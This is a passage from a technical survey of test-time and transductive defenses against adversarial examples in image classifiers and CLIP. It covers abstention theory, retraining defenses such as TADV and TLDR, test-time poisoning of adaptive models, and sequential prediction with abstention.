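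In the third test, the normal images were slightly brighter than those in the training set. The classifier still labeled 98.9% of them correctly, but URejectron rejected them all.

None of this contradicts the theorem behind URejectron, because the theorem gives no useful limit for deep networks and does not cover the one-round version. A deep network can fit almost any labels, so the full algorithm could probably find two networks that agree on the training images but disagree on nearly every test image. It would then make few errors only because it abstained on almost every test image.

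Another reason the guarantee doesn't cover the brightened images is that it counts false rejections only on the original inputs, not on brighter copies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that this failure is strictly outside the guarantee. The failure would still matter to anyone who needs to read traffic signs in bright sunlight.

### Recent defenses for vision-language models

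Much of the work on test-time defenses in 2025 and 2026 concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts an image and a short description of each class into lists of numbers called embeddings and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. People use CLIP for many tasks without retraining it, so a defense that leaves it unchanged is attractive.

Some of these defenses are only loosely transductive. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes test-time adaptation, which updates the model's parameters, from training-free defenses, which don't. *R-TPT* (2025) learns from the test input by adjusting the text prompt for each image. Most of the others correct the image or its embedding without changing the model. A convincing test of either kind needs an attacker who accounts for what the defender will do after receiving the image.

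*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC). The defender first adds a little random noise to the image. If the embedding moves unusually little, which suggests an attack, TTC alters the image to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position. Against attacks with a budget of 4/255, TTC raised average accuracy across 16 datasets from 0.09% to 20.6%. The attacker in the main experiments knew CLIP's parameters but not the defender's test-time operations. The paper acknowledges that adaptive attacks can circumvent such defenses and discusses possible attacks in an appendix.

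*ATAC* (2025) includes a much more informative test. Its defense makes five flipped or rotated copies of each image and measures how their embeddings differ from the original's. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, the defense treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding in the direction that should undo the attack. Across 13 datasets, average accuracy was 80.9% under PGD and only 60.2% without an attack.

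Higher accuracy under attack is a warning sign, and *ATAC* offers an explanation for it. PGD moves the embedding away from the true class, which leaves a trace that the defense can use to recover that class. Letting the attacker change each color value by up to half its full range made the trace clearer and raised average accuracy on six datasets to 88.7%. Accuracy was only 35.4% when the attacker kept to the 4/255 budget but aimed for a particular wrong class.

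*ATAC* then describes two attackers who know the whole defense. One triggers the correction and optimizes the image so that the corrected embedding still gives a wrong answer. This attack reduced average accuracy on six datasets from 76.7% to 7.2% and took about 0.65 seconds per image. The other attacker tries to avoid triggering the correction, which reduced accuracy to 24.3%. Attacks designed for TTC reduced its accuracy on the same datasets from 16.5% to 1.3%. These attackers could optimize through the defender's steps directly, so they did not need GMSA's repeated retraining.

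Later work has not consistently adopted this standard. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) observe that strong noise moves the embeddings of attacked images farther than those of ordinary ones, so they propose activating a defense only when the movement is large. On eight datasets, one version of this method raised R-TPT's accuracy under attack from 61.9% to 72.2%.

However, Malik and colleagues generate all attacks against undefended CLIP and assume that attackers are "unaware of the defense". They call this the standard white-box setting because the attacker knows the underlying model, and they say TTC and R-TPT make the same assumption. An attacker who knew about the noise test could look for images that cause a wrong answer without moving far enough to activate the defense, much like the second attack on ATAC. The reported gain therefore applies to attackers who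 don't know about the defense.

Other recent papers report improvements against a wider range of standard attacks. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.07% to 56.9%. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) presents a defense that remains robust under a 100-step PGD attack that greatly weakens TTC. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) adjusts its correction strength for each image and reports gains across several attack types and budgets. But testing with more steps and more kinds of attack cannot replace testing against an attacker who takes the defense into account. DENT, for example, scored 78.8% under AutoAttack and then lost almost all of its advantage to an attack with a different loss.

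Simulating these defenses usually takes a modest amount of compute. *ATAC* reports that R-TPT took 916 seconds to process 1,000 images, about 250 times as long as undefended CLIP. An attacker who simulated R-TPT ten times for each image would need about two and a half hours for those images, plus the time for the PGD steps.

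## Retraining after the attack, and which ingredient helps

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, transductive adversarial training (TADV) gave the largest improvement over a static network under GMSA. The defender waits for the test inputs, then repeats adversarial training from scratch on a new network, with new random starting weights and new random choices during training. Because this randomness is private, the attacker can't work out exactly which network will label the inputs.

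Chen and colleagues tested TADV by running GMSA with ten simulated networks. They then trained another network with its own random choices and counted its errors on the attacked images.

| Defense and attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Static adversarially trained network, AutoAttack | 45.3% | 86.6% |
| TADV, AutoAttack on a static network | 72.1% | 96.1% |
| TADV, PGD on a static network | 59.1% | 96.5% |
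| TADV, Fixed Point Attack | 58.6% | 95.5% |
| TADV, GMSA-MIN | 57.8% | 95.5% |
| TADV, GMSA-AVG | 54.1% | 94.3% |

Under the strongest attack, TADV was 8.8 percentage points more robust than the static network on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points more robust on MNIST. It was also more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (88.5% compared with 87.7%).

### TADV probably ignores the test inputs

Chen and colleagues describe no step in which TADV learns from the test inputs, although its name suggests that it does. Their training procedure uses batches that are half ordinary training images and half attacked ones.

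The instructions for their released code, *eval transductive robustness*, also suggest this. For TADV, one script trains "all models needed" before a separate script runs the attacks, so those models can't have learned from the attacked images. For DANN, which does learn from the attacked images, the first script trains only an ordinary base model.

The results fit this reading too. The Fixed Point Attack targets the network from the attacker's latest simulated retraining, and it barely outperformed PGD on a static network. If the attacker's intermediate perturbed inputs don't influence training, the latest simulated network predicts the defender's network no better than any other.

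TADV's gain therefore almost certainly comes from the model being unpredictable, not from learning. The same defense would work on a single input, and the defender could train the network in advance if it stayed secret. Retraining for each batch helps because an attacker who has studied the answers to one batch faces a different network on the next.

The attacker's job is also simpler when the defender ignores the inputs. The attacker's draft doesn't affect the defender's network, so there is no bilevel problem to solve. The attacker can train its ten networks once and reuse them against every batch, while the defender has to train a new network each time.

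In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues presented ATRM, which combines adversarial training with DANN's idea of making the network's features for test inputs resemble those for training images. ATRM does learn from the test inputs, and it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.1% to 53.5% against their strongest attacks, close to TADV's 54.1%. The starting points differ, so the two results don't show exactly how much matching the features added. But if ATRM's training also involved fresh random choices, as training normally does, much of its gain may have come from them.

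### What an unpredictable model is worth

Hiding the final network can't reduce its average robustness. As in the earlier example with models A and B, the attacker has to pick one attack for all the networks the defender might produce, instead of tailoring it to one.

TADV's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore at most 54.1% and at least that of the static network, which is itself at most 45.3%. The exact figure depends on how well attacks transfer between separately trained networks. PGD on one network left TADV with 59.1%, and GMSA-AVG on ten networks left it with 54.1%, so an attack on fifty might reduce it further. Training fifty networks would take a lot of compute, but the attacker would have to do it only once.

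The comparison with 45.3% also involves two kinds of attacker, since the attacker on the static network knows its weights and the attacker on TADV doesn't know the retrained model's. A defense that relies on a secret model is normally fragile, but TADV's model is easier to keep secret because it doesn't exist until the attack is over and the defender can discard it after one batch.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) lists as an open problem whether randomness at test time can make models more robust, and warns that such defenses are notoriously hard to evaluate. TADV is modest evidence that randomness can improve robustness.

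### How abstaining doubles the budget

Tramèr's main result is that letting a static model abstain helps about as much as halving the attacker's budget, if we ignore computing time.

Let γ be the perturbation budget. Tramèr counts an abstaining classifier as robust on an image x if it labels x itself correctly and, on every altered version within γ, either gives the right label or abstains. Such a classifier can be converted into an ordinary one that never abstains and is robust at γ/2:

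1. Run the abstaining classifier on the received image z. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search within γ/2 of z for an image that it does label, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within γ/2 of z and the abstaining classifier labels x. Any image the search finds is at most γ/2 + γ/2 = γ away from x. Within that distance, the abstaining classifier either gives the right label or abstains, so the label it gives the found image must be right. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

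The conversion also works in the other direction. The defender takes an ordinary classifier that is robust at γ/2 and abstains whenever some image within γ/2 of the received one would get a different label. Suppose a threshold classifier has its cutoff at 0.50, γ is 0.20, and a "no" point starts at 0.38. The attacker moves it to 0.58, which the classifier alone would label "yes". But the cutoff is within 0.10 of 0.58, so the defender abstains. To get a "yes", the attacker would need to move the point beyond 0.60, which exceeds the budget of 0.20.

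The proof uses the midpoint between the original and the received image, which is within γ/2 of both. The ordinary classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust around the original. If the defender answers, the received image has the same label as the midpoint, so the answer is right. The drawback of this direction is that the defender also abstains on unaltered images that lie too close to the boundary.

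Neither search is tractable to do exactly for neural networks, so Tramèr proposed using the theorem as a plausibility check. The conversions need no additional training data, and current evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A very robust detector should therefore be about as surprising as a very robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. Of 14 published detection defenses, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One reported 75% on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that budget. Most of these defenses had not been tested against attacks designed for them.

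### Abstaining within a third of the budget

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, used the same construction to build a defense. Their defender learns from the test inputs and may abstain, but it faces only small perturbations, unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' defender.

Let x be an original input, z the version the defender receives, which lies within γ of x, and q the point one third of the way from x to z. Then q is at most γ/3 from x and at most 2γ/3 from z. Suppose a classifier h gives the correct label everywhere within γ/3 of q. The defender uses h to label z, but abstains if h's label changes anywhere within γ/3 of z.

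The balls of radius γ/3 around q and z share a point because their centers are at most 2γ/3 apart. If h is constant on the ball around z, the shared point has the same label as both q and z, so the defender's answer is correct. If h is not constant there, the defender abstains, which is not penalized on an altered input. If the attacker did not alter x, then x, q and z are the same point, and the defender answers correctly.

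The remaining step is to limit how often h is wrong at the points q, which the counting argument of Montasser and colleagues does. The bound is the same as before, but errors now include abstentions on unaltered inputs. The condition on the data looks much weaker, because some classifier needs to be correct only within 2γ/3 of the original inputs, compared with 2γ for transduction without abstention.

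### When the learner finds no suitable classifier

The defender doesn't know where q is, so to be safe it has to look for a classifier whose label is constant around every possible q, which means everywhere within γ of z. This requirement is as strict as the earlier rule for test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their learner may find no suitable classifier, and their guarantee that it finds one holds only under the old 2γ condition.

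The narrow-margin example from the section on small perturbations shows the problem. γ is 0.10, the original "no" and "yes" inputs are at 0.35 and 0.65, and the attacker moves them to 0.45 and 0.55. A cutoff at 0.50 that abstains within 0.033 would label everything correctly. But the learner requires a cutoff more than 0.10 away from both received points, and every such cutoff mislabels half of the training data, so the learner returns nothing.

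The learner makes an exception if only one classifier is compatible with any possible position of the points q, as in an example from Palumbo and colleagues. All inputs start at −1 ("no") or 1 ("yes"), cutoffs must be whole numbers, and the attacker can move each point by just under 1.5. The attacker can bring every point to 0, so a defender who must answer gets about half of them wrong. A defender with a cutoff at 0 who abstains within 0.5 of it makes no errors. Abstaining is what helps here, and seeing the test inputs adds nothing, because the training data already single out that cutoff and a static learner that may abstain would do equally well.

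The 2026 bagging results for static learners have also weakened the case for the theorem. Bagging at radius γ/2 and then applying Tramèr's abstention rule gives a static classifier that handles the full budget γ. Its error rate is of order d/n, though with a larger constant than the transductive bound. It needs a perfect classifier only within γ/2, which is less than 2γ/3, and it always finds an answer.

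### TLDR and an attack that seeks acceptance

The practical defense is called TLDR, for "Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection". After receiving the inputs, the defender trains a new network with private randomness to minimize

(loss on training images and their attacked versions) + λ · (worst-case loss near each test input, measured against the network's own prediction).

The second term, which needs no true labels, penalizes the network for changing its prediction near a received image. Palumbo and colleagues set λ to 0 for the first half of training and to 0.176 after that, so that the network had reasonable predictions before it started to reinforce them.

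The defender then uses PGD to search around each test image for a point where the predicted label changes, and abstains if it finds one. The theory suggests a search radius of γ/3, but the experiments used γ/4, or 2/255. PGD can miss such points, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this implementation. Training takes at most twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the defender has to repeat it for every batch, so TLDR suits large batches whose predictions aren't needed immediately.

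Plain GMSA is a poor test of TLDR because it looks for wrong answers without considering whether the defender will abstain. Palumbo and colleagues changed it in two ways. First, they added a term to the attacker's loss:

(ordinary loss at z) + λ′ · (distance from z to p),

where p is the point within the defender's search radius at which the network is closest to changing its label. If the decision boundary runs through the search region, p lies on the boundary and may be close to z. If the boundary is farther away, p tends to lie at the edge of the region. Maximizing the distance therefore pushes z away from the boundary, where the defender will accept it. The attacker switches this term off as long as z still has its correct label, since it first has to cross the boundary.

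Second, the attacker may leave an image unaltered. This helps the attacker if the defender is likely to misclassify the original or abstain on it, because abstaining on an unaltered image counts as an error. The attacker estimates both probabilities from the networks it trained in earlier rehearsals and picks the better option.

On CIFAR-10 with a small network (ResNet-20), the attacks left TLDR with these scores:

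| Attack on TLDR | Robust accuracy, altered images may be rejected |
|---|---|
| GMSA with the ordinary loss | 85.3% |
| PGD with the ordinary loss | 79.4% |
| PGD with the new loss | 78.1% |
| AutoAttack | 75.6% |
| GMSA with the new loss | 73.9% |

With the ordinary loss, GMSA did less damage than plain PGD, even though it anticipates the retraining. GMSA with the new loss was the strongest attack, but AutoAttack, which accounts for neither abstention nor retraining, came within two points of it. That is a small gain from simulating the retraining ten times, and a better attack may be possible.

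With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, TLDR scored 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Palumbo and colleagues compare these scores with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best static networks at the time.

### What the score of 81.6% counts

These comparisons mix two scoring rules. The static networks had to label every image correctly, while TLDR also got credit for abstaining on any image the attacker had changed, however slightly.

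On MNIST, a fixed network that could abstain scored 96.8% even though it abstained on 85.2% of the images. In another test, Palumbo and colleagues widened TLDR's search radius to the full budget. TLDR then abstained on 94.9% of the attacked digits, and its score stayed about the same.

On CIFAR-10, the larger TLDR network abstained on 11.1% of the images it received. It correctly labeled 70.5% of the whole set if the attacker had altered all of the abstained images, and 81.6% if the attacker had altered none of them. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding range is 40.8% to 57.9%.

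Even the lower ends of these ranges are not ordinary robust accuracies, because the attacker was trying to get its images accepted, which is harder than only preventing correct answers. Against a known network with an exact search, the attacker's 8/255 and the defender's 2/255 add up, so the attacker could prevent a correct answer whenever the network changes its label anywhere within 10/255 of the original. If abstentions count as failures, letting a fixed network abstain therefore makes it less robust.

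Tramèr's theorem suggests comparing such scores with a static network's ordinary robust accuracy at half the budget. Palumbo and colleagues made this comparison with networks trained at 4/255. Their ResNet-20 scored 56.4% both at 4/255 without abstaining and at 8/255 when it could abstain. The corresponding scores for the WideResNet were 60.2% and 60.1% on CIFAR-10, and 30.7% for both on CIFAR-100. Their practical search therefore achieved almost exactly the benefit that the theorem guarantees for an exact search.

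By this standard, 81.6% is less remarkable than it looks. The strongest static network on CIFAR-10, from Wu and colleagues in 2025, is 95.8% accurate without an attack and 75.0% at 8/255. The midpoint, about 85%, is a rough estimate of its accuracy at 4/255, and probably a little low, since robust accuracy tends to fall faster at larger budgets. If allowed to abstain, that network might therefore score above 81.6% at 8/255 without any retraining.

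TLDR, however, did not start from such a strong network. The fairest comparison is with the same architecture trained by the same team, which scored 60.1% with abstention alone. TLDR's improvement of more than 21 points over that score must come from retraining after the attack, the test inputs, differences in training or weaknesses in the attack.

The preprint, *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), reported only the smaller network's 73.9%. It said that falling below 79%, the figure from Tramèr's check, was evidence that the evaluation was reliable. The final version omits that remark and reports 81.6%. Exceeding 79% doesn't prove the result wrong, because 79% was the best static accuracy at 4/255 in 2021 without extra training data, and the theorem covers only classifiers fixed in advance.

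### Dividing the credit

Palumbo and colleagues removed TLDR's components one at a time, using the small network. Without the test-input term, the defender still retrains with private randomness but learns only from the training data, much like TADV. The table also includes their results for fixed networks, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Must label every image | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
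| Fixed and known to the attacker | 44.8% | 63.4% |
| Retrained after the attack on training data only | 51.6% | 72.5% |
| Retrained after the attack on training data and test inputs | 51.6% | 73.9% |

Learning from the test inputs contributed almost nothing. Under the strongest attack, it made no difference without abstention and added 1.4 points with abstention. That gain is uncertain because it comes from comparing single results and depends on the attack, with 1.9 points under GMSA-AVG and 0.6 under GMSA-MIN.

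On MNIST, using the test inputs lowered the score from 97.5% to 96.7% with abstention and from 93.5% to 90.0% without it. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that knowing the test inputs is less useful on MNIST because robust predictions are easier there, but that would better explain a lack of improvement than a drop. Another possible explanation is that the test-input term trains the network to keep its own predictions, which reinforces any wrong prediction the attacker has already caused, much as DENT's updates do.

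Retraining with fresh randomness added 6.8 points when the network had to answer and 9.1 when it could abstain. This is reasonably close to the 8.8 points that TADV gained in the earlier experiments. Allowing the network to abstain was associated with the largest differences, 19 to 22 points, but these also reflect the more lenient scoring rule.

The first row is less reliable than the other two because its results come from different attacks. In another comparison, Palumbo and colleagues report 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with abstention, under the same kind of attack that gave 63.4% here. If 45.8% is the right baseline, retraining accounts for much more of the improvement and abstention for much less. The estimate for the test inputs doesn't depend on this baseline.

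The ablation also covers only the small network. Nobody has shown how much each ingredient contributes to the 81.6%, and the test inputs may matter more for a larger network.

### Who has tested TLDR

All five researchers who developed GMSA are among the six who developed TLDR and the attack on it. Their earlier work shows that they can break defenses, and they had every opportunity to design a strong attack. But people who design both a defense and the attack on it can easily overlook a weakness. No independent group seems to have published a retest of TLDR, although its code is public.

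The team checked part of its attack with a method from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). The method slightly modifies a network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then measures how often the attack finds one. A sound attack should succeed at least 95% of the time. With the new loss, the attack succeeded in about 97% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 94% to 95% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 test is not very demanding, since random guessing succeeded in about 82% of trials. The check also covers only attacks on a fixed network, so it doesn't show whether ten rehearsals are enough to predict the effect of retraining.

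Another result suggests that the team's attacks can be too weak. On MNIST, Palumbo and colleagues limited the total change to an image to a Euclidean distance of 5. A fixed network with abstention scored 92.1%. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies that an ordinary classifier exists with a robust accuracy of 92.1% at a distance of 2.5. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 72%, even at the smaller distance of 2.1.

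In the same experiment, TADV scored 91.3% at a distance of 5, where a static network scored 0%. TADV can't abstain and probably ignores the test inputs, so hiding the weights would have to account for the whole difference. Both scores are more likely to reflect weak attacks than real robustness. They are a good reason to repeat the test that produced the 81.6% with more rehearsals and a different attack, though they don't directly contradict it, because that test used a different dataset and limited the change to each color value.

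## Poisoning a defender that adapts across batches and rounds

In the tests of TADV and TLDR, one attacker supplied the whole batch and tried to cause errors on those same inputs. A real service receives inputs from many people. If it adapts to all of them together, one person's inputs can cause errors on other people's unaltered inputs, which can't happen with a static model. Researchers call this attack test-time poisoning.

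Most work on adaptive networks is about adapting to natural changes, such as fog or camera noise, rather than to attacks. The usual test sets are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which add noise, blur and weather effects to standard image datasets.

### How one input affects another

DENT adjusts the network's batch normalization layers, which replace an internal signal z with (z − μ)/σ, where μ is the signal's mean and σ its standard deviation. A frozen network takes μ and σ from its training data, while most adaptive methods recompute them from the test batch.

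Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images. An attacker controls 10 of the 200 images in a batch and chooses them so that the signal is 10 on each. The mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. A signal of 0.4 on someone else's unaltered image then becomes (0.4 − 0.5)/2.4, or about −0.04, so its sign flips.

Inputs can also affect each other through training. TENT, a widely used method, recomputes these statistics and then adjusts the same layers to raise confidence, much as DENT does. Unlike the statistics, these adjustments carry over to later batches.

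### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the Distribution Invading Attack. Let M be the attacker's inputs and B the other people's inputs in the same batch. To cause as many errors as possible, the attacker maximizes

L( Γ(M ∪ B), B ).

The adapted model depends on both M and B, but only errors on B count. A targeted version of the attack tries to make the model assign a chosen wrong label to one image. Another version does the same while keeping the other answers correct, so that the operator is less likely to notice.

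This is a bilevel problem, which Wu and colleagues simplify by ignoring the training step, usually a single small update. They still account for the attacker's effect on the batch statistics, which are simple averages and easy to differentiate. This leaves a single-level problem that the attacker can solve with PGD without knowing which adaptation method the defender uses. The approximation worked about as well as the full calculation, and sometimes better.

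The table shows how often the targeted attack succeeded with batches of 200 images. The ranges cover six adaptation methods.

| Test images | 2.5% malicious | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | not reported | 23–26% | 46–55% | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | not reported | 26–47% | 72–94% | about 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 58–81% | 93–99% | 100% | not reported |

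The highest rate in each range came from the method that only recomputes the statistics. The training step therefore gave a little protection against an attacker who ignored it. In the untargeted version, making 10% of an ImageNet-C batch malicious raised the error rate on the other images from 48% to 79%.

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current parameters and could see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In the main tests it could also submit any valid image. When its perturbations were limited to 8/255, the attack still had a success rate near 100% on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images out of 200.

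Wu and colleagues tested several defenses. Starting from an adversarially trained network helped, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time with 32 malicious images. The defender can also mix the batch statistics with those from training, which the attacker can't influence. When the defender used an adversarially trained network and put 60% of the weight on the training statistics, the success rate with 20 malicious images fell to about 20%. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* explains that another defense, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with statistics based on the median, which a few extreme inputs can't move far. None of these defenses removes the underlying problem, and Wu and colleagues expect that attackers with more malicious inputs could still succeed.

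### Poisoning with less access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such experiments exaggerate the danger. In their setting, the attacker knows the starting model but not its current parameters, cannot see other users' inputs, and has to poison the model while others are using it. Poisoned batches arrive between ordinary ones, so the damage has to come from lasting changes to the model.

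Under these limits, the Distribution Invading Attack lost most of its effect, raising the average error rate on other people's images only from 18.3% to 20.1% across seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C. Su and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks. One makes the model spread its probability across the wrong classes, which leads to large updates. The other makes the model confidently wrong, so the poisoned inputs pass filters that discard uncertain ones. Both keep the network's internal features for poisoned images statistically similar to those for ordinary images, so that the harm carries over to other people's images.

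The table gives error rates on other users' CIFAR-10-C images under the more damaging of the two attacks. EATA and SAR are variants of TENT that filter the inputs they learn from. A frozen network misclassifies 43.8% of these images.

| Adaptation method | No attack | 10% of inputs poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | about 20% | 39% | 62% | 74% |
| EATA | about 18% | 22% | 28% | 45% |
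| SAR | about 19% | 20% | 21% | 27% |

Whether adaptation is worth the risk therefore depends on the method. When the attacker controls a fifth of the inputs, TENT does worse than a frozen network, while SAR still makes less than half as many errors as the frozen network. The error rates of CoTTA and ROID stayed at or below 21% even when the attacker poisoned half of the inputs.

Some of the settings still favored the attacker. By default, half of all inputs were poisoned, and each color value could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. But the attacker did not simulate the defender's training step. An attacker who did might do more damage, so these results don't prove that the more cautious methods are robust.

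Su and colleagues also used GMSA to generate the poisoned inputs. Its average version raised the error rate across four methods from 18% to 25%, while each of the new attacks raised it to 36%. Inputs that fool a model aren't necessarily effective at making it misclassify other inputs.

Keeping the current parameters secret hardly protected the defender. The attacker started with a copy of the original model and updated it using the answers to its own inputs. With this copy, the attack that causes confident mistakes produced an average error rate of 42.0% across TENT, EATA and SAR, compared with 45.5% when the attacker had the real parameters. The other attack's error rate was almost the same in both cases.

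Simple precautions helped much more. Su and colleagues started from a basic method with error rates of 54% and 74% under the two attacks. Making the defender ignore uncertain inputs lowered the rates to 46% and 36%. Requiring consistent predictions on modified copies of each image lowered them to 24% and 20%. Averaging the model slowly over time brought both to about 20%. Su and colleagues did not redesign the attacks for each combination, so the true gains may be smaller.

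Later attacks are designed to make the damage harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* points out that earlier attacks affect all inputs or whole classes, which an operator could detect. The paper's own trigger-based attack may not show up in the model's overall accuracy.

### Poisoning through shared updates

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model. Each client keeps its data and sends a central server only its changes to the model, which the server averages with the others. If the clients adapt to their own unlabeled inputs, a malicious client can harm the others without sharing a batch with them.

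*FedPoisonTTP* adapts the attacks of Su and colleagues to this setting. In its main experiment, five of ten clients were malicious and poisoned half of their inputs. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest clients when the server used ordinary averaging.

| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
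| TENT | 81.2% | 78.0% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| CoTTA | 81.6% | 74.8% | 65.9% | 50.7% |

Frozen models scored about 57% on CIFAR-10-C and 53% on CIFAR-100-C. Under attack, adapted models still clearly outperformed frozen ones on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack removed nearly all of TENT's benefit and made CoTTA perform worse than a frozen model.

Sharing updates gave honest clients almost no benefit in this experiment. Without an attack, clients that ran TENT alone reached 81.1% and 68.6% accuracy on the two test sets, about the same as clients that shared updates. With malicious clients present, honest clients would have scored 67.2% on CIFAR-100-C by adapting alone, 12 points more than with sharing.

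The CoTTA results are harder to interpret. Honest clients that adapted alone also lost 3 to 5 points in the attack scenario, although no poison could have reached them. Some of the loss attributed to the attack may therefore have another cause, such as variation between runs.

Knowing the current parameters made little difference, as in the experiments of Su and colleagues. Across eight ways of generating the poison and two test sets, it changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point in all but one comparison. In that comparison, the attacker with less knowledge did more damage.

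### Goodfellow's case for a moving target

These attacks exploit the model's adaptation. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) argued that a model has to keep changing because an attacker can exploit any fixed model indefinitely.

The argument starts with an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, then repeats that input. Suppose the model has an error rate of 2% and the attacker has 10,000 attempts. Finding a mistake takes 50 attempts on average, and nearly all of the remaining 9,950 then succeed. In general, if r is the ordinary error rate and m the number of attempts, the error rate under attack is about

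(m − 1/r) / m.

Keeping this below 5% over 10,000 attempts would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000, and even that would not be enough for a longer attack. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it leaves some ordinary mistakes for the attacker to find.

Randomizing a fixed model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on some input, the attacker can repeat that input and succeed more than half of the time. A fixed rule for abstaining fails in the same way, as SelectiveNet did on the copied letters.

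Goodfellow's simplest alternative is a model that remembers every input and abstains on any it has seen before. The attacker then has to find a new misclassified input each time, so the error rate stays at or below the ordinary 2%. This works for much the same reason as abstaining on clusters of test points in the interval example, except that the defender doesn't need to see the whole batch first.

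The memory offers no protection against several other kinds of attacker:

- **An attacker who needs only one success.** Someone who wants to enter a building by fooling its face recognition system has no reason to repeat the trick once inside.
- **An attacker who makes small variations.** The defender can respond by rejecting inputs that closely resemble earlier ones, but Goodfellow leaves open who would win that contest.
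- **A white-box attacker with many different mistakes.** This attacker can search a copy of the model in advance, collect 10,000 mistakes and use each of them once, for an error rate of 100%.

Abstaining on repeated inputs also affects honest users. If two people receive the same legitimate email and both submit it to a spam filter, the filter abstains on the second submission. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a harmless message first, so that the filter abstains when others submit it.

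Goodfellow hoped that a better defense could update itself so unpredictably that even an attacker who once knew the whole model would soon lose track of it. Experiments by Su and colleagues are discouraging because their attacker tracked the model's changes closely just by observing its answers. However, the methods in these experiments were designed to improve accuracy, not to be unpredictable. Goodfellow did not expect a changing model to be enough on its own and suggested combining it with abstention, requests for correct labels, and limits on how often each user can query it.

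### Sequential prediction with abstention

There is also a theory of defenders who learn one input at a time. The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues requires the whole test set in advance, which Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider unrealistic in many applications. Their model has T rounds, each with three steps:

1. The attacker either injects an input of its choice or lets a genuine one arrive from a fixed source.
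2. The learner predicts a label or abstains, without knowing which kind of input it has received.
3. The learner sees the correct label.

As in the game of Goldwasser and colleagues, the score counts errors and false rejections, so the defender isn't penalized for abstaining on injected inputs. The attacker can choose misleading inputs but can't falsify their labels, and some classifier in the class labels every input correctly.

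Without abstention, an attacker can force unlimited mistakes even on threshold classifiers by always choosing a point that could still fall on either side of the cutoff. Abstention prevents this if the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are 10,000 rounds. The learner tracks the interval in which the cutoff could still lie. While the interval is wider than 1/10,000, the learner gives the label that most of the possible cutoffs support. Each mistake then rules out at least half of the interval, so the learner makes at most 14 mistakes. Once the interval is narrower, the learner abstains inside it. On average, fewer than one of 10,000 genuine inputs falls there, and an attacker gains nothing by injecting points there.

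For richer classes, the learner measures its remaining uncertainty by the chance that the classifiers still in contention could label a few random genuine inputs in every possible way. Goel and colleagues proved an error bound of order d² · log T for classes of VC dimension d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved it in November 2026. Their learner makes at most

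d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes, and on average abstains on at most two genuine inputs. With d = 10 and a million rounds, that is at most 480 mistakes. Like Rejectron's limit on errors, the limit on mistakes holds even if the attacker can predict everything the learner does.

A defender who doesn't know the source has a harder task, because they would have to estimate it from a history the attacker may have contaminated. Blanchard and colleagues show that mistakes and false rejections can then both be kept to order √(dT), or about 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants. They also prove that no learner can improve on this tradeoff for every class of VC dimension d. Their learner achieves it even when it sees labels only for the cases it predicts, which matters if nobody checks the cases on which it abstained.

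The result for unknown sources assumes an attacker who plans all injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues have a similar guarantee against an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers, but only for classes with additional structure, and with large extra terms. For linear classifiers in two dimensions, the extra term exceeds the number of rounds until tens of millions of rounds have passed, again ignoring constants. The theory therefore gives strong guarantees against an attacker who foresees everything if the defender knows what genuine inputs look like, and much weaker ones otherwise.

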